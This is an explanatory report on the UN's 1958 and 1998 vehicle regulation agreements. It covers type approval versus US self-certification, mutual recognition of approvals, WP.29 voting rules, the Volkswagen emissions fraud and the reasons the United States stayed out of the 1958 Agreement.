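# Mutual recognition and shared technical rules in the 1958 and 1998 UN vehicle agreements

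## How governments check that vehicles are safe

Two United Nations agreements harmonize the technical rules for cars, trucks, motorcycles and their parts. Under the 1958 Agreement, a government that applies a common rule must accept the approvals that other governments grant under the same rule. Under the 1998 Agreement, governments write common rules together, and each then decides whether to put them into its own law. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) in Geneva runs both agreements. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have joined both. The United States, Canada, China and India have joined only the 1998 Agreement.

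Governments that test AI systems now face a similar choice between accepting one another's results and agreeing only on how to test. Vehicle regulators have about 25 years of experience with both arrangements side by side. Understanding these arrangements requires knowing what a government does with a car before and after it goes on sale, which varies a good deal from one government to another.

### One car, two procedures

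Suppose a manufacturer has designed a new hatchback and wants to sell it in both Germany and the United States.

In Germany, a car needs type approval, which is a government authority's decision, made before sale, that a type of vehicle or part meets the rules. The "type" is the design, so the government does not inspect every car. The manufacturer applies to an approval authority, the government body that grants type approvals, in any EU member state and then presents samples of the new model for testing. Depending on the country, a government agency or a private test house designated by the authority does the testing, according to *U.S. and EU Motor Vehicle Standards*, a 2014 study by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Regulators call such a designated laboratory or inspection body a technical service.

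Once one EU member state approves a vehicle type, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the EU. Each car gets a certificate of conformity, in which the manufacturer attests that it matches the approved type. Approval would mean little if the cars leaving the factory differed from the samples, so authorities also check production, a process called conformity of production.

For a long time, European governments mostly checked vehicles before they went on sale. VDA, the German automakers' association, describes the old procedure as mainly the testing of prototypes. In the Dieselgate scandal, Volkswagen was found to have fitted diesel cars with software that recognized a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The European Commission proposed new rules in response, and they have applied since September 1, 2020, as *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner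 cars* (2018) explains. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) states that type approval needed to be supplemented by market surveillance and clearer recall procedures. Member states now have to run regular spot checks on models already on the market and publish the results. If a model fails, the manufacturer has to fix the fault, and the authorities can restrict sales or order a recall.

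In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set minimum levels of performance. Under a system called self-certification, the hatchback's manufacturer certifies that each car meets these standards, without approval from any official, and attaches a permanent label to the car to show this. NHTSA states that it does not certify vehicles or issue approval stickers, labels or certificates.

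Manufacturers can also choose how to determine that a vehicle meets a standard. Each standard describes test conditions and procedures, but NHTSA explained in a notice restating its longstanding position that these govern the agency's own compliance tests. A company may certify a car that could not physically undergo the test in the standard, as long as the car meets the standard.

The US government tests cars after they go on sale. NHTSA has run a compliance testing program since 1968, and it buys the cars it tests from dealers. According to NHTSA's guidance for manufacturers, a company that learns of a safety defect or a failure to meet a standard must notify the agency, owners and dealers, and provide a remedy. If the company doesn't, the agency can urge or order it to recall the model, and the company is liable for penalties. Congress chose this division of labor in 1966. Senator Warren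 Magnuson, whose committee handled the bill, told the Senate that it did not empower the government "to take over the design and manufacturing functions of private industry."

Type approval and self-certification are each stricter in some respects. Type approval can stop a bad design before anyone drives it, but the authority examines samples that the manufacturer provides. Under US self-certification, NHTSA tests cars that any customer could have bought, which makes the tests harder to rig. However, customers are already driving those models by then, and NHTSA tests only some of the models on sale. The EU's spot checks since 2020 have narrowed the difference between the two systems.

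The two procedures also produce different documents, and this difference matters more for the UN agreements. Type approval ends in an authority's official decision, which a second country can accept or refuse. Self-certification, the American procedure, produces only the manufacturer's own statement, so there is no American safety approval for another government to recognize.

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies a car's brakes with its own label, but the government certifies the car's emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the engine meets federal emissions limits before the car can go on sale. The Congressional Research Service compares this process to European type approval and describes three rounds of checks: one before production, one on cars coming off the assembly line, and one on properly maintained cars after several years of use.

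### Four things countries can share

Even seat belts have to meet different rules in the EU and the United States. Suppose a German laboratory has tested the hatchback's belts by pulling on them with a set force. Another country might adopt any of four things here, and they require quite different amounts of trust.

One thing countries can share is the test method, which specifies how the laboratory mounts a seat belt, how hard it pulls and for how long. A country that shares only the method can still have the test run at home and set its own pass mark, so it does not have to trust anyone abroad.

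Test data are the measurements the German laboratory recorded. A country that accepts them saves the cost of a second test and still decides for itself whether the belt is good enough, but it has to trust the laboratory. EPA does something similar within the United States when it certifies cars for greenhouse gas emissions. Carmakers typically run the laboratory cycles that the agency prescribes and submit the results, and the agency decides. Because the choice of laboratory could matter, the original text of the 1958 Agreement allowed a regulation to name the suitably equipped laboratories that had to do the acceptance tests (FCDO, 1965).

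The German authority grants approval by signing. A country that accepts the approval need not examine the test results itself. It relies on the laboratory, and on the authority to interpret the results and make later checks at the factory. When a treaty obliges a country to accept another's approval without further testing, this is called mutual recognition.

Under equivalence, a regulator compares a foreign rule, such as one for seat belts, with its own. If it finds that the foreign rule protects at least as well, it may let in products that meet that rule. The regulator can do this without relying on any foreign laboratory or authority, because the manufacturer can remain responsible for meeting whichever rule it picked. The comparison is hard because two rules may test different things in different ways, while the regulator wants to know how many people each one protects from injury.

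Countries that apply the same UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement share both test methods and approval decisions. The UN Regulations set the technical requirements, the test methods and the conditions for granting and recognizing approvals, according to *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the regional commission that houses WP.29. Authorities also exchange some approval documents through a secure database called DETA, which held about 132,000 approvals from 22 authorities in June 2026, according to a status report posted by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking. Countries must accept each other's approvals only if they apply the same UN Regulation, so the agreement does not involve judging whether different rules are equivalent. The agreement also recognizes self-certification as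 an alternative to type approval, although its member countries largely use type approval.

Under the 1998 Agreement, countries develop common rules called global technical regulations (GTRs), which set performance requirements and test procedures. A GTR binds manufacturers in a country only once that country puts it into its own law. The file for each GTR records the technical rationale, the supporting research, and the costs and benefits that the drafters considered. UNECE states that the agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. It also does not oblige countries to accept foreign test data, though a manufacturer that must follow the same procedure in two countries can presumably run the test once and use the results in both. When experts base a GTR on existing national rules, they review any available assessments of whether those rules are equally effective. These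 assessments help them write the GTR but do not give manufacturers the right to sell their products.

### How WP.29 began, and who belongs now

In June 1952, a UNECE subcommittee on road transport set up WP.29, a working party of experts, to put into practice the technical provisions of the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic. The convention had identified vehicle characteristics as a major cause of crashes. The group first met in February 1953. Most of the governments present were West European, but the United States also attended, on behalf of the occupation zones of Germany. They discussed, among other things, whether a motor vehicle should have one red light at the rear or two, according to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2000).

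The first real agreement also concerned lights. In Rome in 1956, West Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands agreed by an exchange of letters on uniform requirements for headlamps with an asymmetrical passing beam, which reaches further along the driver's own side of the road than toward oncoming traffic. The motives were safety and trade, at a time when Europe was rebuilding and differing national rules could hold up goods at every border. In March 1958 West Germany proposed a general agreement under UNECE, covering uniform conditions of approval and the reciprocal recognition of approvals. Governments concluded it on March 20, 1958, it entered into force in June 1959, and the Rome headlamp rule became the first regulation annexed to it.

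The 1958 Agreement had only European members for four decades, until Japan joined in 1998. That year governments also concluded the 1998 Agreement, proposed by the United States, for countries that were unready or unable to accept mutual recognition. EU documents, including a paper of the Council of the European Union, sometimes call it the "Parallel Agreement". Now responsible for a worldwide agreement, the working party took its present name in March 2000.

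The table shows when each agreement took effect for the main vehicle markets, based on UNECE's published membership lists. The totals come from the UN's treaty records as of spring 2026.

| Contracting party | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | March 1998 | August 2000 |
| Japan | November 1998 | August 2000 |
| South Korea | December 2004 | January 2001 |
| United Kingdom | March 1963 | August 2000 |
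| United States | not a party | August 2000 |
| Canada | not a party | August 2000 |
| China | not a party | December 2000 |
| India | not a party | April 2006 |
| **All parties** | **62** | **40** |

A contracting party is a country or regional organization that has joined an agreement. The figure of 40 comes from the United Nations' status list for the 1998 Agreement, formally the *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*. For the 1958 Agreement, the United Nations listed 60 parties before Cambodia joined in February 2026 and Mongolia in April. WP.29 counts slightly differently. Its session report, which GlobalAutoRegs excerpts, already gave 62 in March, before Mongolia joined. For example, UNECE's 2019 list included Ireland, Cyprus and Malta, which apply the agreement only as EU members and are not on the treaty list.

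Countries that join the 1958 Agreement choose which UN Regulations to apply, so membership alone does not show how much a country has agreed to recognize. South Korea, which uses self-certification at home, declared on joining that none of the UN Regulations bound it, according to the *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Japan began by applying five. Cambodia joined with a declaration like South Korea's, which holds until Cambodia gives further notice, according to the United Nations (2026) notice of its accession. Mongolia made no declaration, so every UN Regulation took effect there on June 28, 2026, according to the United Nations (2026) notice of its accession.

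## The 1958 Agreement: one approval accepted by many countries

If Germany and Switzerland both apply the UN Regulation on headlamps, a German company needs only one approval to sell a headlamp in both countries. The current text of the 1958 Agreement is Revision 3, which took effect on September 14, 2017. The United Nations publishes it with schedules that describe the procedure in detail.

### From application to sale abroad

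The company may file only one approval application for each type of headlamp, but it can file in any country that applies the regulation. If it picks the Netherlands, it sends the Dutch approval authority a detailed description of the lamp, drawings and as many samples as the tests require.

A technical service tests the samples in its own laboratory or supervises tests at the manufacturer's. Some regulations allow the manufacturer to act as the technical service if its laboratory is accredited. If the lamp comes in several variants, the authority must select the worst-case variant and record its reasons.

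Before it grants the approval, the Dutch authority must also check the factory's quality controls or accept a certificate under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. If the factory is in Germany, the German authority can do this check on its behalf. The Dutch authority and the company then agree on a plan for repeating certain tests during production. The Dutch authority reviews the controls at least once every three years, and its inspectors may pick lamps at random for testing. Together, these checks are called conformity of production.

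If the lamp passes, the authority gives it an approval number, and the lamp carries an approval mark. The mark includes a capital E followed by the approving country's number, such as 4 for the Netherlands or 1 for Germany, so a Swiss inspector who finds a bad lamp knows which authority to call. The full approval number also identifies the regulation, the version the lamp met, and the approval's place in the country's sequence. If the company later changes the design, only the Dutch authority can amend the approval.

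Article 3 of the agreement then allows the lamp to be sold in Switzerland. Switzerland must treat the lamp as meeting the relevant part of its own law, and must accept the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Swiss officials may ask the Dutch authority for the information behind its decision, including the test report, but they cannot make the company prove again that the lamp complies.

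The duty to accept other countries' approvals covers only those granted under the latest version of a regulation. Revision 3 also lets authorities grant approvals under older versions, but other countries may refuse them. OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from the carmakers' international federation written while governments were still drafting the revision, notes that approvals under older versions may still be widely accepted, but acceptance is not guaranteed.

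### What governments keep control of

The agreement lets each member choose which UN Regulations to apply, since few governments would agree to accept every foreign approval for every part of a car. New members' choices have varied widely. Andorra listed eight regulations that it would apply, according to the United Nations treaty record. Australia, Thailand and Viet Nam joined without applying any. Uzbekistan, which joined in October 2025, chose all but eleven, according to Verdragenbank. A member can add a regulation later, and it takes effect there 60 days after the notice.

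A new regulation takes effect for every member except those that object or announce that they will not apply it. This probably explains why some recent regulations are applied by more parties than older ones. In June 2021, 56 parties applied the 2015 regulation on hydrogen vehicles, while 43 applied the 1995 regulation on side impacts, according to vote records posted by GlobalAutoRegs.

A country that applies a UN Regulation can also keep its own rule on the same subject. Switzerland, for example, could write its own headlamp standard and let manufacturers choose between that and the UN Regulation. It could also accept lamps built to American standards, or set no standard at all. OICA explains that the country's only obligation is to accept valid UN approvals as proof of compliance, so Switzerland could not require every manufacturer to follow the Swiss standard.

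A country can stop applying a regulation by giving one year's notice. During that year, it must keep accepting approvals under the version that applied to it when it gave notice, so it can avoid an amendment it dislikes. Approvals it granted earlier stay valid, and its authority must keep supervising the factories concerned. GlobalAutoRegs noted in December 2024 that Australia had stopped applying a regulation on couplings for agricultural vehicles. When the EU joined in 1998, it stated that it might withdraw from a UN Regulation that differed from its own directives, so that it would no longer have to recognize approvals under that regulation. A country can leave the whole agreement on twelve months' notice, and approvals it has granted remain valid for a further twelve months.

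Voting rules also protect members from regulations they oppose. New regulations have to clear two hurdles:

1. The committee of all contracting parties votes. At least half of the parties must be present, and four-fifths of the votes cast must be in favor. Revision 3 raised this threshold from two-thirds.
2. The UN Secretary-General notifies every party, and they have six months to object. If more than one-fifth of all parties do so, the regulation fails for everyone.

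Amendments go through the same two steps, but only the parties that apply the regulation take part. An adopted amendment binds all of them, so a party that voted against it must either accept it or stop applying the regulation.

The EU votes as a bloc and casts the votes of all its member states, currently 27 out of roughly 60. That is enough to block any new regulation but not to pass one alone. If every party voted, the EU would have needed about 13 other votes under the old two-thirds threshold and needs about 21 under the current four-fifths threshold.

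Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so a few parties can adopt an amendment. In June 2021, for example, the parties adopted an amendment to the steering regulation by seven votes to none, with 27 abstentions. The EU has 27 member states, so it presumably abstained as a bloc. Forty-six parties applied the regulation, and ten objections in the following six months would have stopped the amendment.

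### When an approved product is faulty

Suppose Swiss inspectors find that some of the Dutch-approved headlamps dazzle oncoming drivers and do not meet the regulation. Article 4 sets out what happens next:

1. Switzerland notifies the Dutch authority, which must see that the company corrects the fault.
2. If the lamps fail a technical requirement, the Dutch authority must immediately tell all other parties and keep them informed of what it is doing.
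3. Having weighed the effect on safety or the environment, any party may ban the sale and use of the lamps on its territory until the company has fixed them. It must report the ban to the committee's secretariat.
4. If the lamps still do not comply after three months, the Dutch authority must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. It can extend the deadline by up to three more months if it gives reasons and no other party applying the regulation objects.

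Faults in paperwork, markings or production controls have a longer deadline of six months. The same procedure applies when the Dutch authority discovers the problem itself.

Switzerland can protect its own roads, but only the Netherlands can cancel the approval that lets the lamp into all the other markets. The two authorities may also disagree about whether the lamp is faulty, because a regulation can be ambiguous. If they do, they first try to settle the matter between themselves, then take it to the WP.29 expert group responsible for that regulation. The group's chair must seek a unanimous decision where possible. If the regulation's wording is the problem, WP.29 amends it, which takes time.

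### New technology and whole vehicles

A fixed technical rule can also exclude a product that is better than anything its drafters had in mind. Revision 3 has an exemption procedure for products whose new technology conflicts with one or more requirements of a regulation.

Suppose the company's next headlamp works in a way that the regulation does not allow. The Dutch authority can give it a provisional approval, valid only in the Netherlands unless other countries choose to accept it. The authority must then send the committee a file explaining the conflict, with test results showing that the lamp is at least as safe as the regulation requires. The committee can authorize the exemption by a four-fifths majority, refuse it or send it to the expert group. If the committee authorizes the exemption, more than one-fifth of the parties applying the regulation can still stop it by objecting within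 one month.

Once the exemption is approved, countries that apply the regulation must accept the lamp, except those that notified their disagreement or asked to wait. Any time limit on the exemption must be at least three years. In return, by the next session of the expert group, the Netherlands must propose an amendment to add the new technology to the regulation. If it does not, it must withdraw the exemption. Each exemption thus obliges governments to consider updating the common rule, instead of leaving one manufacturer with a permanent special permit. The procedure covers single products, and governments adopted separate rules for automated driving in 2026.

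For its first six decades the agreement covered only systems and parts, so a car could have dozens of internationally recognized approvals and still need national approval for the whole car. UN Regulation No. 0, in force since July 2018, allows countries to recognize approval of the entire vehicle, according to UNECE. It has few technical requirements of its own. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R0 International Whole Vehicle Type Approval* explains that the regulation sets out how a manufacturer can combine its approvals under many UN Regulations into one.

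The combined approval replaces only some national requirements. Regulation No. 0 can include several levels of stringency, and a country that applies it must accept approvals at the highest level but can refuse lower ones. A manufacturer can still obtain a lower-level approval and use it in countries that choose to accept it. Countries can also opt out of the scheme entirely, and Regulation No. 0 is among the eleven regulations that Uzbekistan declined.

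### How much the agreement adds to trade

Carmakers want common rules because different rules force them to build different versions of the same car. Freund and Oliver (2015) give the example of the 2014 Ford Fusion, whose American and European versions shared about 80 percent of their parts, and Ford had to make the rest separately. Their paper, *Gains from Convergence in US and EU Auto Regulations*, estimated how much car trade grew when countries joined the 1958 Agreement. They wrote it during negotiations on a US–EU trade deal and favored closer alignment, partly because they found similar rates of road deaths in the US and the EU.

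They used a method called difference-in-differences. Greece joined in 1992, for example. Its car trade with existing members may have grown afterwards, but it might have grown anyway, perhaps because Greeks were getting richer. So the method compares that growth with the growth of Greece's trade with similar countries outside the agreement. The difference between the two is the estimated effect of joining. Freund and Oliver did this for all members at once, with data on passenger car exports from 1970 to 2013, using an equation of this form:

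log of exports from country *i* to country *j* in year *t* = exporter effect for that year + importer effect for that year + fixed effect for the pair + β × (1 if both are members, otherwise 0) + error

The exporter and importer effects control for anything that changes a country's trade with all its partners, such as a recession or a more productive car industry. The pair effect controls for lasting features of the two countries' relationship, such as distance or a common language. β then measures the change in trade between two countries once both belong to the agreement.

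| What the equation includes | β (standard error) | Implied rise in car exports |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the 1958 Agreement | 0.205 (0.118) | 23% |
| The same, plus EU membership | 0.197 (0.118) | 22% |
| The same, plus whether the two countries drive on opposite sides | 0.388 (0.138) | 47%, if they drive on the same side |

Their headline figure of more than 20 percent comes from the first two rows. The estimate is rather imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 percent to a rise of about 55 percent.

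The evidence in the third row is stronger. Countries whose car trade is already growing may be more likely to join, in which case the growth would be a cause of membership rather than a result. To test this, Freund and Oliver looked at pairs of countries that drive on opposite sides of the road. Even under identical rules, a manufacturer has to build two versions of a car for such a pair, because a headlamp designed to light the right-hand verge, for example, is unsuitable in Japan. Common rules should therefore help these pairs less, and the estimated effect for them was about zero. If the agreement had merely attracted countries with growing trade, these pairs should have shown growth as well.

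However, this test is not conclusive, because most countries that drive on the left are islands or lie far from continental Europe, so the comparison also separates neighbors from distant trading partners. Trade among continental neighbors could have grown for reasons unrelated to vehicle rules. Freund and Oliver do control for EU membership and report that the results held up when they controlled for other trade policies and ran a placebo test.

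A bigger problem is that the study treats a country as a full participant from the day it joins, although South Korea, Thailand and Australia all joined without applying any regulations. This probably makes the estimate too low, since these countries initially had no duty to accept any approval. It also means that the estimate reflects membership as a whole and can't show the effect of a particular regulation. Several of the countries counted as new members, such as Slovenia and Slovakia, were also successors to states that had joined in the 1960s, so they add little before-and-after evidence.

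The paper's abstract describes the effect as only slightly smaller than that of joining the EU, but in the version that controls for EU membership, joining the EU goes with a rise of about 94 percent, roughly four times as much. Freund and Oliver also predict that US car exports to countries that drive on the right would rise by about 35 percent if the United States aligned its rules, though the gains might take longer because American and European firms have already built factories in each other's markets. An earlier estimate by the consultancy Ecorys, which they discuss, put the gain from removing US–EU differences at about 10 percent. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but its size is much less certain.

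### The Volkswagen case

A Swiss driver with a Dutch-approved headlamp depends on the competence and honesty of Dutch officials. WP.29 has long known that this dependence is the system's weak point. UNECE's guidance document *Resolving Interpretation Issues and Requirements for the Technical Services* (2007) states that the system's credibility relies on the integrity of member countries and their approval authorities. It adds that technical services interpret the regulations every day, and that some of their decisions "can be poorly judged".

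Manufacturers choose the authority and usually pay for the tests, so an authority with a reputation for being difficult can lose business. No international inspectorate checks the authorities. Each country assesses its own technical services, though it must follow common standards and share the assessment reports on request. Revision 3 made one part of the 2007 guidance binding. An authority that has to make a significant interpretation of a regulation must now consult its counterparts abroad and give them 14 days to reply. In 2026 WP.29 also backed a tighter standard for technical services that audit manufacturers' management systems (UNECE, *1958 Agreement*, 2026).

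Volkswagen's diesel fraud showed how badly mutual recognition can fail. The company needed approval under EU emissions law, which relies on mutual recognition as the 1958 Agreement does. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Volkswagen's diesel models, and authorities in Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom also approved cars from the group. None of these authorities noticed the software that cut pollution only during the laboratory test.

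The discovery came from the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The California Air Resources Board and the EPA pressed the company for an explanation and refused to certify its next diesel models without one. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe.

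The EPA had certified the US versions of these cars before they went on sale, and its laboratory tests had also missed the software, so the case does not show that American certification was simply better. Testers independent of the manufacturer exposed the fraud with a test that the software did not recognize. US regulators then had strong leverage because Volkswagen needed a new certificate for each model year.

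Conformity of production checks would not have caught the fraud either, because these cars matched the approved type, including its software. Any later check that compares cars with the approved design will miss a fraud in the design itself. Other European countries could have tested the cars on the road, but each had accepted Germany's approval to avoid repeating the work.

The authorities that had missed the fault were also responsible for correcting it. In October 2015 the German authority ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in Germany, and owners in other countries had to wait for it to approve fixes. In December 2016 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against the four countries that had approved the group's cars, because they had not penalized the company.

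### How the EU changed its rules

The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, which keeps mutual recognition but makes each country less reliant on the approving authority. Each member state must now test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. At least a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. A country that finds a dangerous or non-compliant car can restrict it on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it.

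The regulation also gives the European Commission powers it lacked during the scandal. It can test cars itself, order a recall across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros per vehicle. It also now reviews how national authorities grant approvals, which provides a check on those that are too lenient.

The minimum number of tests is small, at 50 vehicles a year for a country with two million new registrations. Still, a manufacturer can no longer assume that only one authority will check its vehicles. Countries outside the EU also benefit, because EU authorities grant UN approvals too and a fault found in Europe will probably become known elsewhere.

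The 1958 Agreement requires the approving authority to review production. Unlike EU law, it does not require anyone to buy finished cars from dealers and test them, and it gives no central body the power to order a recall or impose a fine. Governments outside the EU that want this protection have to run the tests themselves.

### Countries that ask for more paperwork

Mutual recognition can also fail in the importing country. In March 2021 tire makers complained to WP.29, through the European Tyre and Rim Technical Organisation (ETRTO), that several member countries were demanding additional documents for imported tires that already had UN approvals. They asked for guidance on countries that did not follow the rules (ETRTO, *1958 Agreement*, 2021). Associations of carmakers, parts suppliers and motorcycle makers supported the complaint, although they said their own members had not met similar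 problems.

WP.29 responded by quoting Article 3, which bans further testing and documentation. It invited governments to report any obstacles to recognition and agreed to return to the subject at its next session. The session report does not name the countries concerned.

A tire maker has few other options at the UN. Only a government can bring a dispute under the agreement, so the company would need one to act on its behalf. The agreement provides for binding arbitration, but members can opt out when they join, and about a dozen have done so, including the EU, South Korea and Russia. An importing country that requires an extra certificate therefore risks little more than a complaint in Geneva, unless its own courts or a separate trade agreement give the company another way to challenge the requirement.

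## Why the United States did not join the 1958 Agreement

As a UNECE member, the United States could have joined the 1958 Agreement, but it never has. NHTSA gave the official explanation in a footnote to *Agency Policy Goals and Public Participation in the Implementation of the 1998 Agreement* (2000), a Federal Register notice. The agency said that it was not feasible to develop safety rules in what was then a mainly European forum, and that its enforcement procedures were incompatible with the duty to accept foreign approvals.

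Self-certification only partly explains why the United States did not join the 1958 Agreement, though people in the car industry often give it as the only reason. American manufacturers certify their own cars, whereas the Agreement is based on government approval. But the Agreement has explicitly allowed for self-certification since 1995, and South Korea, which uses it, joined in 2004. In 1996 the head of NHTSA announced that the United States intended to sign, provided that WP.29 changed first.

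### A forum built for Europe

In January 1999, 55 countries took part in WP.29, but only 28 European countries were parties to the 1958 Agreement, according to NHTSA's *Agency Priorities and Public Participation in the Implementation of the 1998 Agreement* (1999). Japan was also a party, having joined six weeks earlier. American delegates could attend and argue but not vote. The agency wrote that this had limited its influence over the content of the rules.

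NHTSA noted that other parts of the world outside Europe had also begun to use WP.29's regulations as a reference, which spread European rules rather than American ones. Presumably, a car designed for American rules might need changes before it could be sold in a country that had copied a European rule.

Writing common rules with Europe had also proved difficult. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, NHTSA tried several times to develop a shared side-impact test, according to NHTSA and EPA's *International Regulatory Harmonization, Motor Vehicle Safety* (1996). Regulators' priorities on both sides of the Atlantic kept changing, and the attempts failed. The United States and Europe ended up with separate side-impact standards.

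This first reason explains the early decades better than the later ones, because the United States still stayed out after Japan joined in 1998 and Australia in 2000, which made the forum less European.

### How American law decides whether a car complies

The second reason comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which created the American system. The act requires every safety standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". In 1972, in a case Chrysler had brought, a federal appeals court explained that the last requirement means a compliance test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that the result must come from measuring instruments rather than opinion.

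Under self-certification, a manufacturer must be able to tell from the standard whether its products pass, because no NHTSA official judges them before they go on sale. A UN Regulation can leave more to judgment because an approval authority can exercise it, for example by picking the worst-case variant of a headlamp.

NHTSA begins its own work later, by testing products already on the market. If one fails, the agency investigates, and the manufacturer can present its data. If the agency then orders a recall, the manufacturer must fix the fault for free but can challenge the order in court. A manufacturer that took reasonable care can avoid penalties but must still carry out the recall.

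Suppose the United States had joined the 1958 Agreement, applied the headlamp regulation and accepted the full duty of recognition. NHTSA buys Dutch-approved headlamps in Ohio, and they fail its test. The manufacturer can reply that the Dutch approval already makes the lamps lawful in every country bound to recognize it.

NHTSA's next step would depend on what had gone wrong. If careless manufacturing had made the lamps differ from the approved type, the United States could notify the Dutch authority and prohibit sales of the lamps under UNECE's *Agreement Concerning the Adoption of Uniform Technical Prescriptions for Wheeled Vehicles* (1995), the version in force when NHTSA wrote its footnote. But if the design was faulty and the Dutch laboratory had missed it, the lamps would match the approved type. The 1995 text had no procedure for that case, although the current one does.

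In both cases the Dutch authority would be responsible for getting the manufacturer to correct the fault. NHTSA's strongest power is to order a free repair for every owner. To use it, NHTSA must itself find that a product breaks the law, but the treaty would have required it to accept the approval as proof that the product complied. A foreign approval can be evidence in the American system, for example that a manufacturer took care, but it can't settle whether the product complies, because the act leaves that question to NHTSA and the courts.

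The approval may also not cover every American requirement. In a 1996 comparison of seat-belt rules, which NHTSA and EPA reprinted, carmakers listed a device for locking a child seat in place among the American requirements. The UN Regulation did not require one, so a European approval for a belt did not show whether the belt met that requirement.

American rulemaking procedure was another obstacle. NHTSA and the EPA wrote that their statutes and the general law on federal rulemaking prevented them from committing in advance to adopt rules made in Geneva. Under the 1958 Agreement, a party has only six months to object before a new regulation takes effect for it, and American agencies usually need longer to publish a proposal and consider public comments. The United States could have objected to every new regulation to gain time and adopted the useful ones later, but under the 1995 text each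 objection also counted toward the number that would defeat the regulation for all parties.

### Can a self-certifying country join?

VDA, the German carmakers' association, states in *Harmonization of conditions for approval* that the United States is "fundamentally barred" from the agreement, because self-certification is incompatible with type approval. OICA, the carmakers' international federation, disagrees, saying it "would be perfectly possible" for a self-certifying country to join and apply UN Regulations.

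The agreement's text supports OICA's position on membership. Article 1 of the 1995 version names self-certification as an alternative to type approval and describes it much as NHTSA practices it, with officials testing samples from the market. It also lets a new member decline every regulation. UNECE's 2000 guide to WP.29 states that the agreement does not exclude self-certifying countries. The UNECE secretariat based the guide on a draft by the American representative, so American officials probably knew that self-certification alone did not bar the United States from joining.

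It is less clear what a self-certifying member would owe the others. In the 1995 text, the main duties and several of the rights belong only to countries that apply a regulation "through type approval". Read literally, the text treats the two kinds of member quite differently:

| Under the 1995 text | Member using type approval | Member using self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on new regulations | Yes | Yes |
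| Vote on amendments to regulations it applies | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to grant approvals to products that qualify | Yes | No |
| Duty to treat foreign approvals as meeting its own law | Yes | No |
| Procedure for reporting faulty products to the approving authority | Yes | None stated |
| Right to the information behind a foreign approval | Yes | None stated |

On this reading, the United States could have applied the headlamp regulation and let manufacturers certify that their lamps met it. NHTSA could have kept testing lamps without treating any foreign approval as final.

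OICA reads the agreement more strictly, holding that a self-certifying country that applies a regulation must accept approvals as proof, as any other country applying it must. The manufacturer would certify that its lamp meets the UN Regulation and produce the Dutch certificate if asked for proof. Revision 3 seems to have moved toward this reading, since its ban on further testing and certification is not limited to countries that use type approval. A self-certifying member's remaining obligation therefore depends on which regulations it applies, and a member that applies none has no approvals to accept.

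Emissions rules also count against the simple explanation, because the EPA certifies engines before sale. If self-certification were the only obstacle, the United States could have joined and applied only the regulations on exhaust emissions, but it did not. The more general obstacle is that American law assigns these decisions to particular American agencies. The Clean Air Act makes the EPA responsible for certifying engines, and the Safety Act makes NHTSA responsible for enforcing safety standards.

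### How South Korea fits in

South Korea promised the United States in a 1998 agreement on car imports to develop a self-certification system. It applied no UN Regulations when it joined the 1958 Agreement a few years later, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Republic of Korea* now lists 52.

In 2013, while WP.29 was drafting Revision 3, the Korean government took the view that a country may adopt a UN Regulation without replacing its own law with it, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Korea Position on Draft revised 1958 Agreement* (2013). The country then accepts foreign certifications under the regulation but does not enforce it at home. Korea added that its own system has no conformity of production checks. Domestic manufacturers can thus continue to certify to Korean standards, while a foreign approval offers another way into the market.

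However, GlobalAutoRegs also calls Korea's acceptance of the agreement "nominal" and notes that the Korean system includes neither type approvals nor mutual recognition of them, although Korea uses the test procedures from certain UN Regulations. If that is accurate, a manufacturer with a Dutch headlamp approval still has to certify the headlamp to Korean rules, and the approval mainly saves it from repeating the test. The 2013 position suggests that the approval should be enough. Korea may accept approvals under some regulations but not others, but its membership alone is poor evidence that it accepts them.

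The Korean example shows that a country can combine self-certification with membership, but not that it can combine it with full mutual recognition. NHTSA's footnote was about recognition, so Korea does not contradict it. The United States could have joined on Korea's terms, but the benefits would have been limited because a member that applies no regulations can vote on new ones but not on amendments to existing ones, and 110 regulations already existed by 2000.

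American manufacturers could get UN approvals without their government joining the Agreement. Under UNECE's 1995 text, a Dutch approval could cover a product made outside the member countries, as long as the Dutch authority designated the country of manufacture. An American company could apply in the Netherlands and sell across Europe. Joining and recognizing UN approvals would have given foreign companies easier access to the American market, but American companies already had this route into Europe.

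### Would Europe have outvoted the United States?

The United States also objected to the 1958 Agreement's voting procedure, which allowed decisions by majority, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the proposal for a Council Decision* (1999). In that document, written when Parliament was considering the 1998 Agreement, the committee on industry and trade put most weight on the difference between certification systems in explaining why the United States had not joined the older agreement.

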